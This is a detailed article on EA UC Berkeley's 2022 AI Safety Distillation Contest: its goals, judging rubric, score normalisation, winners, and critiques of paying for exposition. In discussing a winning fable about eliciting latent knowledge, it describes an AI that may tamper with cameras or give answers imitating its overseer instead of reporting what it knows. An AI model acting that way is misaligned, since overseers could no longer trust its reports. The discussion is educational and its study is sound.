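# The 2022 AI Safety Distillation Contest and Its Results

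## Why the contest was held and what it asked students to write

In spring 2022, EA UC Berkeley ran the AI Safety Distillation Contest, a writing competition for university students. EA UC Berkeley is a student group at the University of California, Berkeley, and part of effective altruism, a movement of people trying to work out how to do the most good, many of whom consider advanced AI one of the gravest risks to humanity. Entrants chose a piece of AI safety research and tried to explain it more clearly than the original did. The prize for the best entry was $2,500.

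### Distillation and the call for distillers

A distillation in this sense is a clearer explanation of existing research, written for readers who would struggle with the original. (In machine learning, the word also has an unrelated meaning, which is training a small model on a larger one's outputs.) The contest's usage comes largely from *Research Debt* (2017), in which Chris Olah and Shan Carter compared reaching the frontier of a field to climbing a mountain. Everyone who gets to the top adds a few stones, so the next climber has further to go. The title adapts "technical debt", the programmers' term for the extra work later created by writing code in a hurry. Research builds up a similar debt when people explain results badly or leave ideas half-digested. In March 2022, a month before the contest opened, an EA Forum user called Lizka recommended the essay and its vocabulary on the forum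 in *Distillation and research debt*.

The direct inspiration came from John Wentworth, a researcher in alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. His *Call For Distillers* (April 2022) complained that many technical alignment researchers write up their ideas so poorly that other people can't follow them. It said that those who write well take longer to get to new results, because a good intuitive explanation takes a lot of work. Wentworth gave the example of his own post about what makes something an abstraction. After working out the rough mathematics, he needed about two more months to explain it decently, and he still didn't think much of the explanation. He also hadn't managed to write a good account of why the result was interesting.

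Wentworth's remedy was for someone other than the researcher to work out what the mathematics means intuitively and why it matters, and then write that down. He described two versions of the job. An "independent" distiller works alone from published research, supplying the motivation, fresh examples and the intuitive story behind an argument. He pointed to Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, though for a more popular audience than Wentworth had in mind. An "adjunct" distiller works directly with one researcher or a small team and writes regular accounts of what they are thinking, as Mark Xu had done for the alignment researchers Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. Wentworth thought an adjunct might also speed up the research by coming up with good examples while the work was still going on.

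All of this depends on the distiller taking up less of the researcher's time than the writing would have. Wentworth's list of the skills a distiller needs has that condition built in:

- inventing intuitive examples unaided, while reading a mathematical argument or talking one through
- extracting the core intuitive story from the mathematics
- writing and drawing well enough to get technical intuitions across to a wider audience
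- doing most of the work of crossing the communication gap, so that neither the researcher nor the reader has to spend much effort
- for an adjunct, turning out decent pieces quickly and often, without too much perfectionism
- for an independent distiller, doing all of it with little help

That is a demanding list, and the first two items call for real comfort with mathematics. Wentworth nonetheless thought that starting out was straightforward. A newcomer could pick some research, distil it, and show the result to a funder when applying for a grant, bearing in mind that the first few attempts might not be very good. A student contest fits this bit of advice well. It fits the rest of the post less well, since Wentworth wanted people who would get good at distilling and keep doing it, and a contest pays for single pieces. (Wentworth himself later agreed, in response to *How to get people to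 produce more great exposition* (May 2022), that his call had not addressed the main bottleneck.)

### The organisers and their aims

Aris Richardson organised the contest. She posts as "Aris" on LessWrong and "a_e_r" on the EA Forum, where her profile, *Aris Richardson*, now gives her full name and links to the Berkeley group's website. She has a degree in psychology, according to RAND's staff page *Aris Richardson*, and has since become a doctoral student in public policy at RAND's graduate school. Akash Wasil built the infrastructure for the contest and chose the recommended readings. Just before this, he and Richardson were the two judges of a contest for posts about running effective altruism groups, and Wasil announced the prizes in *Round 1 winners of the Community Builder Writing Contest* (2022).

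The distillation contest was the second in a series that Richardson called Artificial Intelligence Misalignment Solutions, or AIMS. She had earlier run a smaller AI safety contest at Berkeley, which drew seven entries. The third, in autumn 2022, was a science fiction contest in which entrants imagined that they could edit their own source code and explored what might go wrong. Richardson described it in *Seeking Student Submissions* as a "nerd-snipey recruitment method" for the start of the school year. Nerd-sniping is slang for catching technical people with a puzzle they can't leave alone.

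Recruitment was a large part of the plan for the distillation contest too. Richardson set out her aims in *Calling for Student Submissions*, which she posted on the EA Forum on 23 April 2022 and on LessWrong a few hours later. She thought students had trouble finding tangible ways to engage with AI safety. She hoped that a series of contests would give promising students some social capital (a prize they could point to), let them test whether alignment work suited them, and become a brand that computer science students recognised and winners recommended to their friends. She wanted the distillation contest in particular to recruit computer science students who had never heard of effective altruism or alignment, get those already interested more involved, and "potentially" produce useful distillations that would make the research more accessible.

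Five of those six aims concern people, or the contests' reputation among them. Only the last, which Richardson qualified with "potentially", concerns texts. The contest was therefore mostly field-building, which means bringing people into a research field and helping them progress, rather than doing the research. This affects how to judge whether the contest worked. Mediocre explanations would do little for the problem Wentworth described, but the contest could still succeed by Richardson's aims if some of the people who wrote them stayed in the field. Her list may be incomplete, since she mentioned a few other purposes that she might write about later.

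Richardson set up an optional interest form for students who had not yet written anything. She asked organisers at other universities to advertise it, partly so that she could build a database of students interested in AI safety. On the *AIMS Distillation Contest Submission Form*, she asked entrants how many hours they had spent reading and writing, and told them to leave out any hours they would have spent anyway. Wasil had also asked for hours in the community-builder contest. With her version of the question, Richardson was trying to estimate the contest's counterfactual effect, the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it.

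### The task and the recommended readings

Students had four steps to follow, the last of them optional:

1. Choose an article, post or paper on AI safety that would benefit from a clearer explanation.
2. Say which ideas or sections need distilling. This could be a whole work, part of one, or several works together.
3. Write the distillation, which had to contain a clearer explanation and also a new example or a new application of the research.
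4. If the research is trying to solve some problem, propose an additional solution.

The third step requires more than a summary. Someone can paraphrase a paper without understanding it, but making up an example that works is much harder. The requirement also matches the skill at the top of Wentworth's list. Richardson added that a good distillation focuses on the most confusing part of the original and helps readers see how its ideas relate to other alignment research. She warned entrants that they would probably have to read beyond the work they had chosen.

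Her two models of good distillation were quite different from a second-year student's attempt to explain somebody else's technical paper. One was a roadmap that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote to help readers find their way around his own series of essays, *The Most Important Century*. The other was the work of the blogger Scott Alexander, a very experienced writer who had turned several complicated dialogues about AI, and once a meme, into readable posts.

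Wasil's reading list was closer to what students would actually face. It contained:

- the technical papers from the Alignment Fundamentals curriculum, a reading course for newcomers, and especially its optional readings
- Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles*, a sequence of posts that builds up the case for worrying about advanced AI
- Hubinger's *Risks from Learned Optimization*, on the possibility that training produces a system with goals of its own, different from the goal its designers trained it on
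- posts by Wentworth, among them *The Pointers Problem*, which argues that people's values refer to things in their own mental models of the world and are therefore hard to specify to a machine
- debates about "outer" alignment (whether the training objective captures what the designers want) and "inner" alignment (whether the trained system really pursues that objective)
- the technical report on *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, about getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading

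Entrants could choose a text outside the list, but the judges might not find it "convoluted enough to need distillation". Choosing a text is hard for a beginner. A chemistry student who read the EA Forum copy of *Call For Distillers* was excited by the idea but asked where to find research worth distilling and what a great distillation looked like. Readers of Richardson's announcement suggested more texts, including papers by Dan Hendrycks, Abram Demski's work on decision theory, and Vanessa Kosoy's work on infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent should reason when its hypotheses only partly describe the world.

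### Criteria and prizes

*Calling for Student Submissions*, Richardson's announcement, listed six criteria: depth of understanding, clarity of presentation, rigour, concision, originality of insight and accessibility. Concision was judged relative to content, so a longer piece had to convey more. Judges might also prefer entries that brought several sources together or that could introduce a topic. Richardson gave no weights, and the criteria can conflict, since rigour that satisfies a specialist will often confuse a newcomer. When a LessWrong reader asked who the audience was, she answered that entries should be aimed a few levels below the original's audience. If the original was written for alignment researchers, an entry that a computer science student could follow was good, and one that worked for somebody who had never heard of alignment might be better still. She added that accessibility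 was far from the only factor.

The advertised prizes were $2,500 for first place, $1,250 for second, up to five of $500 and up to ten of $250. That makes at most seventeen prizes and $8,750. (The group did award seventeen in the end, with six of $500 and nine of $250.)

One EA Forum reader proposed paying about $200 for every entry above a certain bar. The reader argued that more people would take part if they were surer of being paid, and that even a second distillation of the same text would get a student thinking about alignment and help identify promising candidates. Richardson objected that she couldn't find a bar that tracked quality. If she promised a prize for 1,000 words on two papers, she might rule out somebody whose best entry was 1,500 words on one. The reader replied that her own criteria would do, and that anyone with about 40 hours of reading and discussion could apply most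 of them reasonably well. The reader had a point, since many of Richardson's aims were about bringing people in, but ranked prizes do more for her other aim of creating a credential that sets a few students apart. She kept the ranking and left open the possibility of extra awards if many entries were valuable.

### Eligibility, format and dates

Students in any country could enter, but they had to write in English. Richardson used EA Berkeley's *AIMS Distillation Contest Interest Form* to extend eligibility to people graduating that spring and those starting university in the autumn. Students could enter more than once. They could use a pseudonym, because publishing winners' names was meant to benefit the winners. They could also post their distillation online before the deadline if they labelled it as a contest entry.

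Master's and doctoral students could also enter the contest, but Richardson deliberately kept this out of the advertising to avoid intimidating undergraduates, her main audience. When Alexander mentioned the contest on his blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Open Thread 221*, he called it an "undergraduate" contest, and a reader then wrote to ask whether master's students could enter. Richardson told one doctoral student that she might have to mark graduate entries more harshly or create a separate tier for them.

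Richardson limited the contest to students because she had created it to help build up university groups, wanted students to feel they had an advantage, and thought competing with professionals might put them off. One reader asked her to admit independent researchers and people who had taught themselves the subject, and another had finished a degree and found a job but still wanted to take part. The rule makes sense for field-building, but it would have been odd if the goal had been to get the best possible explanations of alignment research, because it excluded people who had the time and interest to write them. Richardson relaxed it for the science fiction contest that autumn, updating the rules to let non-students compete for a separate $500 pool.

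Richardson relaxed the format rules during the contest in response to readers' comments. At first she accepted only PDF files, because she assumed entries would be plain prose and wanted them to be easy to read. A LessWrong reader found this surprising when people who explained machine learning research were moving towards interactive articles, and mentioned Distill, the online journal that had published Olah and Carter's essay. Another pointed out that a LessWrong post would reach far more people than a PDF, since even one extra click loses readers, and would have a comment section. Richardson changed the submission form to take links as well as attachments. She also planned to encourage entrants to submit to Distill, until an EA Forum reader noted that the journal had gone on hiatus in 2021. Accepting links meant that an entry published as a forum post could find readers besides the judges,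 and those readers could say publicly whether the explanation had helped them.

Both forms opened on 13 April 2022, ten days before the announcement on the EA Forum. The original deadline was 20 May, but the submission form later listed 27 May. Richardson had planned to name the winners in late May or early June but announced them on 26 July.

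## How the entries were judged and who won

Richardson afterwards advised other organisers to allow more time for judging than they think they need. She wrote that it is hard to find people who can score entries at short notice, especially if they are doing AI safety work themselves.

### The judges

Before the deadline, a reader of *Calling for Student Submissions* asked who the judges would be. The reader, who had no technical background, worried that it might be fairly easy to write a distillation that seems good but contains subtle, possibly important misunderstandings that someone outside the field would struggle to catch. Conversations with better-informed friends had exposed important gaps in the reader's own understanding, which had felt decent for an amateur.

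Richardson replied that someone better connected than she was had drawn up a list of 15 possible judges, grouped by how much they knew about alignment. She was fairly sure at least one person with a full-time alignment job would read the submissions, probably someone with a doctorate in computer science. She didn't plan to release the list because she thought entrants might pander to a particular judge's background, and because she wanted to be free to add people at the last moment.

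Richardson had five judges, all actively working in alignment, and two of them scored each entry. This addresses much of the reader's worry, but not all of it.

Alignment covers many kinds of work, so an entry on image classifiers, for example, could have gone to two judges who had never read the original paper closely. Such judges can tell whether an explanation is coherent, but they may not notice where it departs from the paper. Richardson did not say how she matched judges to entries, so it is unclear how often this happened.

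### The scoring sheet

Judges marked each entry on five of the six criteria that Richardson had announced in April. Her July description of the rubric leaves out the sixth, rigour, and she did not comment on the change. She may have included it under depth of understanding. The omission matters a little because an entry can be clear, short, original and accessible and still get the research wrong.

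The rubric had two more items, which Richardson called "extra-subjective". One was the "X-Factor", a bonus for qualities the other criteria missed, such as a great application of the material or a synthesis of several sources. Judges could add as many points as they liked, though Richardson told them most entries would not earn any. The other was a "Subjective Rating", for which judges had to ignore the rubric and rate the entry from 1 to 10, with decimals allowed.

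Every entry had to contain a new example or application, but the rubric had no separate line for one, so the X-Factor score covered it. The risk was that one enthusiastic judge's X-Factor score could outweigh all the other scores.

### From scores to places

Some judges mark more generously than others, so Richardson divided each score by the average score that judge gave. If a judge's average was 40, a score of 50 became an adjusted score of 1.25. An adjusted score above 1 meant that the judge had rated the entry above their own average.

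Nineteen of the 48 entries scored above 1 with both judges. There were only seventeen prizes, so Richardson mostly compared these nineteen with one another. She ranked their adjusted scores from highest to lowest, then added together the ranks of each entry's two scores. The entries with the lowest totals won.

Suppose, for example, that entries A, B and C all go to the same two judges, one of whom gives an average score of 40 and the other 60.

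| Entry | First judge (average 40) | Second judge (average 60) | Adjusted scores | Places | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 66 | 1.80 and 1.10 | 1 and 6 | 7 |
| B | 52 | 75 | 1.30 and 1.25 | 2 and 3 | 5 |
| C | 48 | 69 | 1.20 and 1.15 | 4 and 5 | 9 |

B wins, although A's adjusted scores have a higher average (1.45 against about 1.28). The first judge thought A was extraordinary, but only the first-place rank counts toward A's total. A score of 53 from that judge would have given A the same total as 72 did.

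Whether this is a flaw depends on what the prizes are for. Adding up the judges' rankings makes it hard for one judge to make an entry win, which is useful when judges can give unlimited bonus points. But the X-Factor was meant to help entries that were amazing in some unexpected way, and using rankings reduces that advantage.

Another weakness of dividing by the average is that it corrects for a judge who is generous overall but not for one who spreads scores widely. For example, two more hypothetical judges both average 40. The first gives scores between 34 and 46, so the best entry in that pile gets 1.15. The second gives scores between 20 and 60, so the fourth-best entry in that pile might get 52, or 1.30, and place ahead of the first judge's favourite. The usual remedy is to subtract the judge's average from each score and divide the result by the standard deviation, which measures how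 widely that judge's scores vary.

Neither method corrects for the chance that some judges were assigned stronger entries than others. The 48 entries were each read twice, so each of the five judges would have scored about nineteen if they shared the work evenly. A judge who happened to get strong entries would have a high average, and dividing by it would lower those entries' scores as though the judge had been lenient.

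Richardson also reviewed the entries she called "controversial", which one judge had scored above average and the other below, to see whether any deserved a prize. One had a very high score from one judge and a score barely below average from the other, and its average was high enough for an award. The record of the judges' scores later turned out to contain an error, and the entry received $500. Richardson did not give the scores before or after the correction.

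### How far the judges agreed

Even if the judges had no shared view of quality, some entries would get two above-average scores by chance. If each judge put a proportion *p* of entries above their own average, both would be expected to favour *p*² of the entries. That would equal the actual 19 out of 48 if *p* were about 0.63.

So chance alone would be expected to produce 19 double approvals only if judges put about 63% of entries above average. A few terrible entries could cause that by dragging the average down and leaving most of the others above it. Large X-Factor bonuses would do the opposite, pulling the average up and leaving most entries below it. If judges put half the entries above average, chance would produce about 12 double approvals and perfect agreement would produce 24. The actual 19 is a bit more than halfway between them, which is respectable for a task this subjective.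 The judges probably agreed to some extent, but the published figures can't establish it.

Richardson published neither the number of controversial entries nor the full table of scores. The number would help a lot in estimating what share of all scores were above average, since there would be 10 controversial entries if the share were half and about 22 if it were 63%. With the table, readers could also check whether the same entry would have won on plain averages or standard deviations, and how many prizes depended on the X-Factor.

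Each entry was read only twice, so the difference between a $500 entry and a $250 one is weak evidence that one was better. After its 2023 contest for essays about AI, the funder Open Philanthropy similarly wrote that it could easily imagine a different panel reasonably choosing different winners.

### The winners and the money

Adam Khoja of UC Berkeley won first prize for *Understanding Selection Theorems*, which distills a research programme that Wentworth proposed. Gabriel Wu of Harvard came second with *The Geometry of Adversarial Perturbations*, which explains a paper on small changes to images that fool image classifiers. Six more students won $500 each.

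| Prize | Winner | University |
|---|---|---|
| First | Adam Khoja | UC Berkeley |
| Second | Gabriel Wu | Harvard University |
| $500 | Callum McDougal | Cambridge |
| $500 | Jasper Day | University of Edinburgh |
| $500 | Harrison Gietz | Louisiana State University |
| $500 | Sasha Sato | UC Berkeley |
| $500 | Chinmay Deshpande | Harvard University |
| $500 | Yash Dave | UC Berkeley |

Richardson linked to these students' entries, except Day's, which she did not yet have permission to share. She also gave nine awards of $250 and three honourable mentions, and listed the other finalists on the EA Berkeley website. If the top two prizes were the advertised $2,500 and $1,250, the prizes totalled $9,000, $250 more than the advertised maximum.

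Seventeen of the 48 entries (35%) won money. The requirement to be rated above average by both judges excluded most entrants. The main comparison had nineteen entries for seventeen prizes, so its elaborate ranking had little effect on who won and mostly determined how much each winner received.

This was close to the EA Forum reader's proposal to pay about $200 for every entry above a fixed standard, roughly a B-minus at school. The reader expected originality to be the hardest criterion to judge, because it requires knowing which ideas are already in circulation. They also guessed that noisy marking would let a seriously flawed entry through only about 2% of the time.

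Richardson thought the real standard was whether judges who knew more about AI safety than she did believed the entrant had communicated the idea really well. She suggested "honorable mentions" to recognise more people. A reader disliked that name for any award that came with money because it made the award sound smaller than it was.

The bar Richardson ended up using was an average, which moves with the entries, while the reader's is fixed. If every student had written a much better distillation, about as many would still have fallen below the average. A fixed standard would have rewarded all of them. It would have cost at most $6,200 more, or $200 for each of the 31 entries that won no money.

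### Berkeley's share of the prizes

Three of the top eight entries came from UC Berkeley, the organisers' own university, which supplied only five of the 48. A random draw of eight would include three or more Berkeley entries about 3% of the time. That is unusual enough to need some explanation, but eight winners is a small sample, and Berkeley's entrants may simply have been good. Most of the Berkeley entries came from students with no previous contact with the group, and one of those students won $500, so personal acquaintance can't explain the whole pattern.

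Richardson did not say whether the judges read the entries without names, which would have made favouritism easier to rule out. Hiding the names would have taken some effort, because the *AIMS Distillation Contest Submission Form* told entrants to put their surname and first name in the title of any PDF. Entries posted online were even harder to disguise. *Croesus, Cerberus, and the magpies*, a fable about eliciting latent knowledge, appeared on LessWrong under its author's name on the day of the deadline, with a line identifying it as a contest submission. Khoja's winning entry went up on the same site a few hours later.

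## What the entries and their readers show about explanation by contest

Khoja and Wu, who took the top two prizes, both wrote for newcomers. Khoja assumed some familiarity with agency and expected utility, and Wu assumed a general background in mathematics. Their texts are worth working through because anyone can check an explanation against what it explains, whereas the judges' scores can't be checked that way.

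### Khoja's floor-mopping robots

*Understanding Selection Theorems* is about the kinds of agent that an environment tends to produce. An agent here is anything that pursues goals, such as an animal, a trader or a robot. Unfit animals die out, bad traders go bankrupt, and AI researchers scrap designs that don't work. A selection theorem is a mathematical result about what the survivors will be like. Khoja thought strong selection theorems could make it easier to know what an aligned AI system looks like and how to build one.

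Wentworth opened *Selection Theorems* (2021) by asking what the "type signature" of an agent is, then asked which data structures could represent a goal. Khoja began with a story about someone who is building a robot to mop and polish floors and has two prototypes. Robot A judges a mopped room to be cleaner with polish until it has applied the polish, then judges it to be cleaner without, so it applies and removes polish forever. Robot B mops, polishes and moves on to the next room. If the builder holds a photograph of a different room up to A's camera, A behaves as though it were in that room, while B recognises that something is blocking its view and moves to see past it. A builder who keeps choosing the better prototype will end up with robots structured more like B.

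Khoja introduces the term "type signature" only at this point. In programming, a type signature states what kind of data a function takes in and returns. "Add 1" and "multiply by 2" have the same signature, since both turn one real number into another. An agent's type signature similarly describes, in general terms, its parts, the kind of data that represents each part, and how the parts relate to each other and to the world. Robot A's model of the room, for example, is little more than the current camera image. That would be fine for playing Pac-Man, where the screen shows everything a player needs to know, but it represents a building poorly. Khoja also imagines a Robot C whose decisions come out as English sentences, so it stands next to the mop repeating "pick up mop" instead of picking it up.

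The second half of the entry applies this vocabulary to coherence theorems, a family of results about rational choice. Khoja's simplified version has four assumptions:

- The environment selects agents for how much they can get of some measurable, interchangeable resource, such as money.
- Every agent has a set of possible states of the world.
- Actions work like bets, which may cost some of the resource now and pay out later, depending on how the world turns out.
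- Every agent has some component that chooses between actions, and this component can work in any way at all.

The best agent therefore chooses as an expected utility maximiser would. Such a maximiser scores how good each outcome is, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each action and takes the action with the highest total. The assumptions fix part of the agent's type signature (the states, the bets and the existence of a chooser), and the theorem supplies another part, the chooser's behaviour.

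Khoja left out the proof and didn't return to the robots to give an intuition for it, so a newcomer has to take the central result on trust. The robots could have supplied that intuition. If A had to pay a penny to apply polish and another to remove it, each round would cost it two pennies and leave the room unchanged, so any rival without the loop would end up richer.

Khoja also conflates behaviour with structure. The theorem is about how the best agent acts, but Khoja's next sentence is about agents whose decision-making components lack the right form. An agent could act like a utility maximiser without containing anything that looks like one. Khoja makes almost this point later, when listing weaknesses of coherence theorems, by noting that real agents may not have the components that the theorem requires. Khoja also lists the objection that the theorem assumes the resource, when a better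 theorem would derive it. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) has since proved selection theorems about agents' internal structure. Under uncertainty, an agent with strong average performance must have a world model and a belief-like memory.

One LessWrong reader thought this was probably the best-written contest entry they had seen so far, but corrected one of its claims. Khoja had written that A's goal caused trouble because it took the current state of the room as an input, while B's goal did not. The reader replied that B's goal probably takes the state of the room as an input too. B has a utility function, which turns the state of a room into a number, and B acts to raise that number. A may instead go directly from the state of the room to an action, or to the state it wants next, without using such a number.

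A second reader defended Khoja's wording. On this reading, B compares the room with a fixed goal, and A compares it with a goal that changes whenever the room does.

Both readers have a point. A room can affect the calculation either as the candidate the robot is rating or as the place where the robot is standing while it rates. B's ratings depend only on the candidate. A's depend on both, so its preferences flip as soon as the polish goes on. Khoja's sentence doesn't distinguish between these two roles. Khoja thanked the first reader, offered to make corrections once the results were out and asked about other errors, but the original sentence was still there more than a year later.

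This is the kind of subtle mistake that worried the reader who asked Richardson about the judges. It didn't do much damage here, since the reader who found it thought the examples were basically correct and conveyed the right intuition, but it took someone who already knew the subject to notice it.

### Wu's four kinds of image classifier

Wu explained *Universal adversarial perturbations*, a 2017 paper by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a neural network misclassify it. In the paper's example, a network recognises a photograph of a coffeepot but labels it "macaw" after a change that a person can barely see. Changing each colour value by at most 10, on a scale from 0 to 255, was enough. More surprisingly, some perturbations were universal, meaning that one fixed pattern fooled the network on a large fraction of images.

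*The Geometry of Adversarial Perturbations* first explains how a network turns pixels into a label, and then describes every possible image as a point in space. The network divides this space into regions, one for each label, and a perturbation makes the network mislabel an image by pushing its point over a boundary.

Wu distinguished three sets of images. Almost all possible images look like random noise. A tiny fraction show something a person could recognise, and only a fraction of those would ever turn up in real life. The altered coffeepot is recognisable, but nobody would normally come across it, so a network can be nearly perfect on real photographs and still be easy to fool.

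The entry adds a classification of networks by how easily small changes fool them. In the table, *D* is the set of real-life images, *B* is the set of small changes, *f* gives the network's label, ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is".

| Category | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∀*I* ∈ *D*, ∀Δ ∈ *B*: *f*(*I*) = *f*(*I* + Δ) | No small change fools the network on any image |
| 2 | ∀*I* ∈ *D*, ∃Δ ∈ *B*: *f*(*I*) ≠ *f*(*I* + Δ) | For every image, some small change fools the network |
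| 3 | ∃Δ ∈ *B*, ∀*I* ∈ *D*: *f*(*I*) ≠ *f*(*I* + Δ) | One small change fools the network on every image |
| 4 | ∀*I* ∈ *D*, ∀Δ ∈ *B*: *f*(*I*) ≠ *f*(*I* + Δ) | Every small change fools the network on every image |

Categories 2 and 3 contain the same symbols in a different order. In Category 2 the attacker sees the image and then picks a change to suit it, but in Category 3 the attacker has to pick the change before seeing the image, so it must work on any image.

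A number line shows how this can happen (the example is not Wu's). Suppose a network labels everything from 0 to 1 "dog", from 1 to 2 "cat", from 2 to 3 "dog" again, and so on, and that a change of up to 0.2 counts as small. A dog photo at 0.9 and a cat photo at 3.1 are both vulnerable, but the dog has to move right and the cat has to move left, so no single small change fools the network on both, which puts them in Category 2. If the cat photo is at 3.9 instead, a shift of 0.2 to the right takes both photos over a boundary, which puts them in Category 3. The intervals are equally wide in both cases, and only the cat photo's position within its interval differs.

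Wu makes the same point with two-dimensional drawings. For Category 2, the boundaries are wrinkled and point in all directions, so most images lie close to one. For Category 3, the real images all sit on the same side of their regions, and moving them in one direction carries them all across the boundary. Wu was tempted to draw a stack of thin pancakes, but decided that this would falsely suggest that all the regions had to be the same shape. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, had also linked universal perturbations to particular classes, by analysing how a network's raw class scores respond. Wu's picture shows how one direction could work on every image but leaves out this link.

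Wu described the formulas as rough, and they do have some faults. Wu was pleased that only the type and order of the quantifiers ("for every" and "there is") varied between them, but Category 1 also has an equals sign where the others have ≠. No network can satisfy Category 4 as written, because a change of zero counts as small and doesn't change the label, and neither does any sufficiently tiny change to an image that isn't right on a boundary. The formula needs a minimum size for the change. Wu's drawing in effect has one, since each cluster of real images sits inside its own small bubble. These faults don't spoil the comparison between Categories 2 and 3, which readers are most likely to remember.

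### A fable about hidden knowledge

*Croesus, Cerberus, and the magpies* departs much further from the style of its source, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagined an AI system that predicts what cameras will show if people follow a given plan. Some plans would involve tampering with the cameras so that everything looked fine whatever was happening. The system would in some sense know about the tampering, and the problem is how to get it to report it.

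In the fable, King Croesus trains the three-headed dog Cerberus to guard a cave full of gold from magpies. One head predicts what a map of the cave will look like after each action, another answers the king's questions, and the third learns what the king would approve of. Croesus rewards correct answers with cookies. One day a magpie vanishes from the map, and the second head reports that it has left the cave. That may be true, or the magpie may be under the gold, where the map doesn't show it, and the head may be giving the answer Croesus himself would have guessed. A head that honestly translates what the dog knows and a head that imitates the king would both have earned every cookie in training, so the king can't tell which one he has.

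Croesus then proposes remedies, and his friend Lydia finds a way for each to fail. For instance, he suggests giving fewer cookies for slow answers because he thinks honesty is quicker than imitating a person. Lydia replies that Cerberus may think about the world in smells, and translating them into human terms could take longer than the imitation. Their exchange follows the method of the original report, and a glossary at the end matches the characters to its technical terms. The author admitted that the story covers the problem only superficially, but a patient reader could still learn why it is hard without encountering any machine learning.

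### The case against relying on prizes

The contest had a critic while these entries were being written or had only just gone in. *How to get people to produce more great exposition*, the LessWrong post from May 2022, named both the contest and his call for distillers as things that had been "bugging" its author. The critic compared four ways of getting more good explanations:

- encouraging people to write them
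- paying for them
- having good explainers mentor others
- treating exposition as a science, by studying what makes explanations work and developing techniques that others can use

The critic thought that good exposition depends heavily on taste, is hard to learn alone, and is something hardly anyone can produce reliably. The critic compared it with writing mathematical proofs. Bright school students do both terribly, but they can take a course to get better at proofs, and no such course exists for explanations. Encouragement and money make most sense if plenty of people can already explain things well and only need a reason to do it, so the critic expected that relying mainly on them would lead to "a bunch of mediocre explanations". Mentorship at least treats explanation as a serious skill, but it doesn't scale well and tends to keep what the mentors know inside a small circle. The critic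 wanted the scientific approach to lead and the other three to support it.

Wentworth agreed with the criticism, but thought prize money can still work when very few people are good at explaining, as long as the funder can tell who they are. He thought this should be easier than spotting great work in most fields, because explanations are public and even people with less expertise can judge them. The main risk is that readers may believe they have understood when they haven't. He suggested having them use what they have supposedly learned.

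That is a good answer in principle, but the contest didn't include this step. All five judges worked in alignment, and people who already understand an idea can't easily tell whether a text would teach it to someone else. Another commenter described this failure, in which every expert admires an explanation that beginners still can't follow. Richardson's rubric included a score for accessibility, but the judges had to imagine how a beginner would read each entry.

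In a follow-up, *Exposition as science*, the critic suggests sorting mathematical examples into four kinds: obvious examples, surprising examples, obvious non-examples and surprising non-examples. In the critic's experience, most textbooks stick largely to the obvious examples. Khoja's A and B make a good contrasting pair, but the entry has no example of a plausible-looking result that fails to be a selection theorem, so a newcomer could easily finish it unsure what counts as one. The critic also suggests explicitly modelling the reader's state of mind, including any misunderstanding the reader could easily fall into, as Wu did with the pancakes. A contest could have sent entrants advice like this before they began writing.

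### Who benefited from the explanations

A commenter who strongly agreed with the critic said that most of the distillations they had seen, including many of their own, had been useful as a learning exercise but "completely useless for most other people". The commenter was probably Adam Shimi, since they had received a draft of *Exposition as science*, in which the critic thanks Shimi for comments on a draft. They were talking about distillation in the alignment community generally and gave no count.

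This criticism of the contest is weaker than it sounds, because one of Richardson's aims was to get students to learn about alignment. Wu reported that inventing the four categories had helped in understanding the geometry. A reader of *Call For Distillers* had spent several months writing unoriginal explanations on entering the field, and called it a great way to learn. An EA Forum user called grant argued that good-but-not-great distillations by newcomers also have direct value if a senior researcher checks them for errors, which takes much less time than writing them. The correction to Khoja's entry was such a check, though nobody had arranged it.

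When people publish all those learning exercises, good distillations can become harder to find. A LessWrong reader made this point in a later review of *Call For Distillers*, after what they saw as a wave of distillation projects. Some of the results had been great, but many had been "kinda meh", and the reviewer had begun to flinch at posts with "distillation" in the title. The reviewer thought that writing a distillation is a natural way to learn, but that most people doing it aren't skilled yet. The reviewer also noted that contests, and distillation exercises at SERI MATS (a programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors), don't automatically produce people who distil as a job. A week after Richardson announced the winners, JulianHazell (2022) asked for something closer to that job in *Another call for EA distillers*, a dedicated person or small team to summarise important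 ideas for the wider effective altruism community.

An entry is also weaker evidence of its author's understanding than it was in 2022. At that time, a clear explanation with a fresh example that worked was a decent sign that the student understood the research. By 2026 a language model could expand a two-sentence prompt into a decent essay, and there is no obvious reason it couldn't supply the fresh example too. Students can still learn a lot by writing explanations themselves, but a judge can't easily tell from the finished text whether they did. A similar contest today would probably need to question its finalists, for example by asking a finalist like Khoja to explain what is wrong with a robot the judges had just made up.

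The biggest gap in the evidence is about readers. Potochnik argues in *Scientific Explanation* that a satisfactory account of explanation must consider whether explanations create understanding in their audience, and there is very little evidence on whether the entries did. Richardson, who didn't study computer science, found them helpful, and a couple of other readers told her the same. That is encouraging, but she organised the contest, and Wentworth warned against relying on readers' feeling that they had been helped.

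How hard a text is also depends on who is reading it and when. Wasil had listed *Risks from Learned Optimization* among the works students might distil, but one LessWrong commenter considered it a distillation already, and among the most valuable in alignment. The newcomer they were talking to had found every sentence difficult at first, but found the paper much easier some months later.

Nobody tested whether people understood more from an entry than from the research it explained, though a small test would not have been hard to run. One reader of *Call For Distillers* suggested sitting with someone from the target audience while they read, asking them to think aloud, and noting where they got stuck. For a fairer comparison, an organiser could give half a group of computer science students Wu's entry and the other half the original paper, with the same amount of time to read. The organiser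 could then describe a few new classifiers and ask the students which of them a single perturbation could fool on every image.

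## What the organiser's records show about turnout and recruitment

Most of Richardson's aims concerned people, and her records are the main evidence on those aims. She received more than 50 submissions from students at 26 universities, and 48 remained after she removed revisions and accidental duplicates. Separately, 165 people filled in the optional interest form.

### Turnout at Berkeley and elsewhere

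| | Interest forms | Entries | Entries per 100 interest forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | 30 | 5 | 17 |
| Everywhere else | 135 | 43 | 32 |
| Total | 165 | 48 | 29 |

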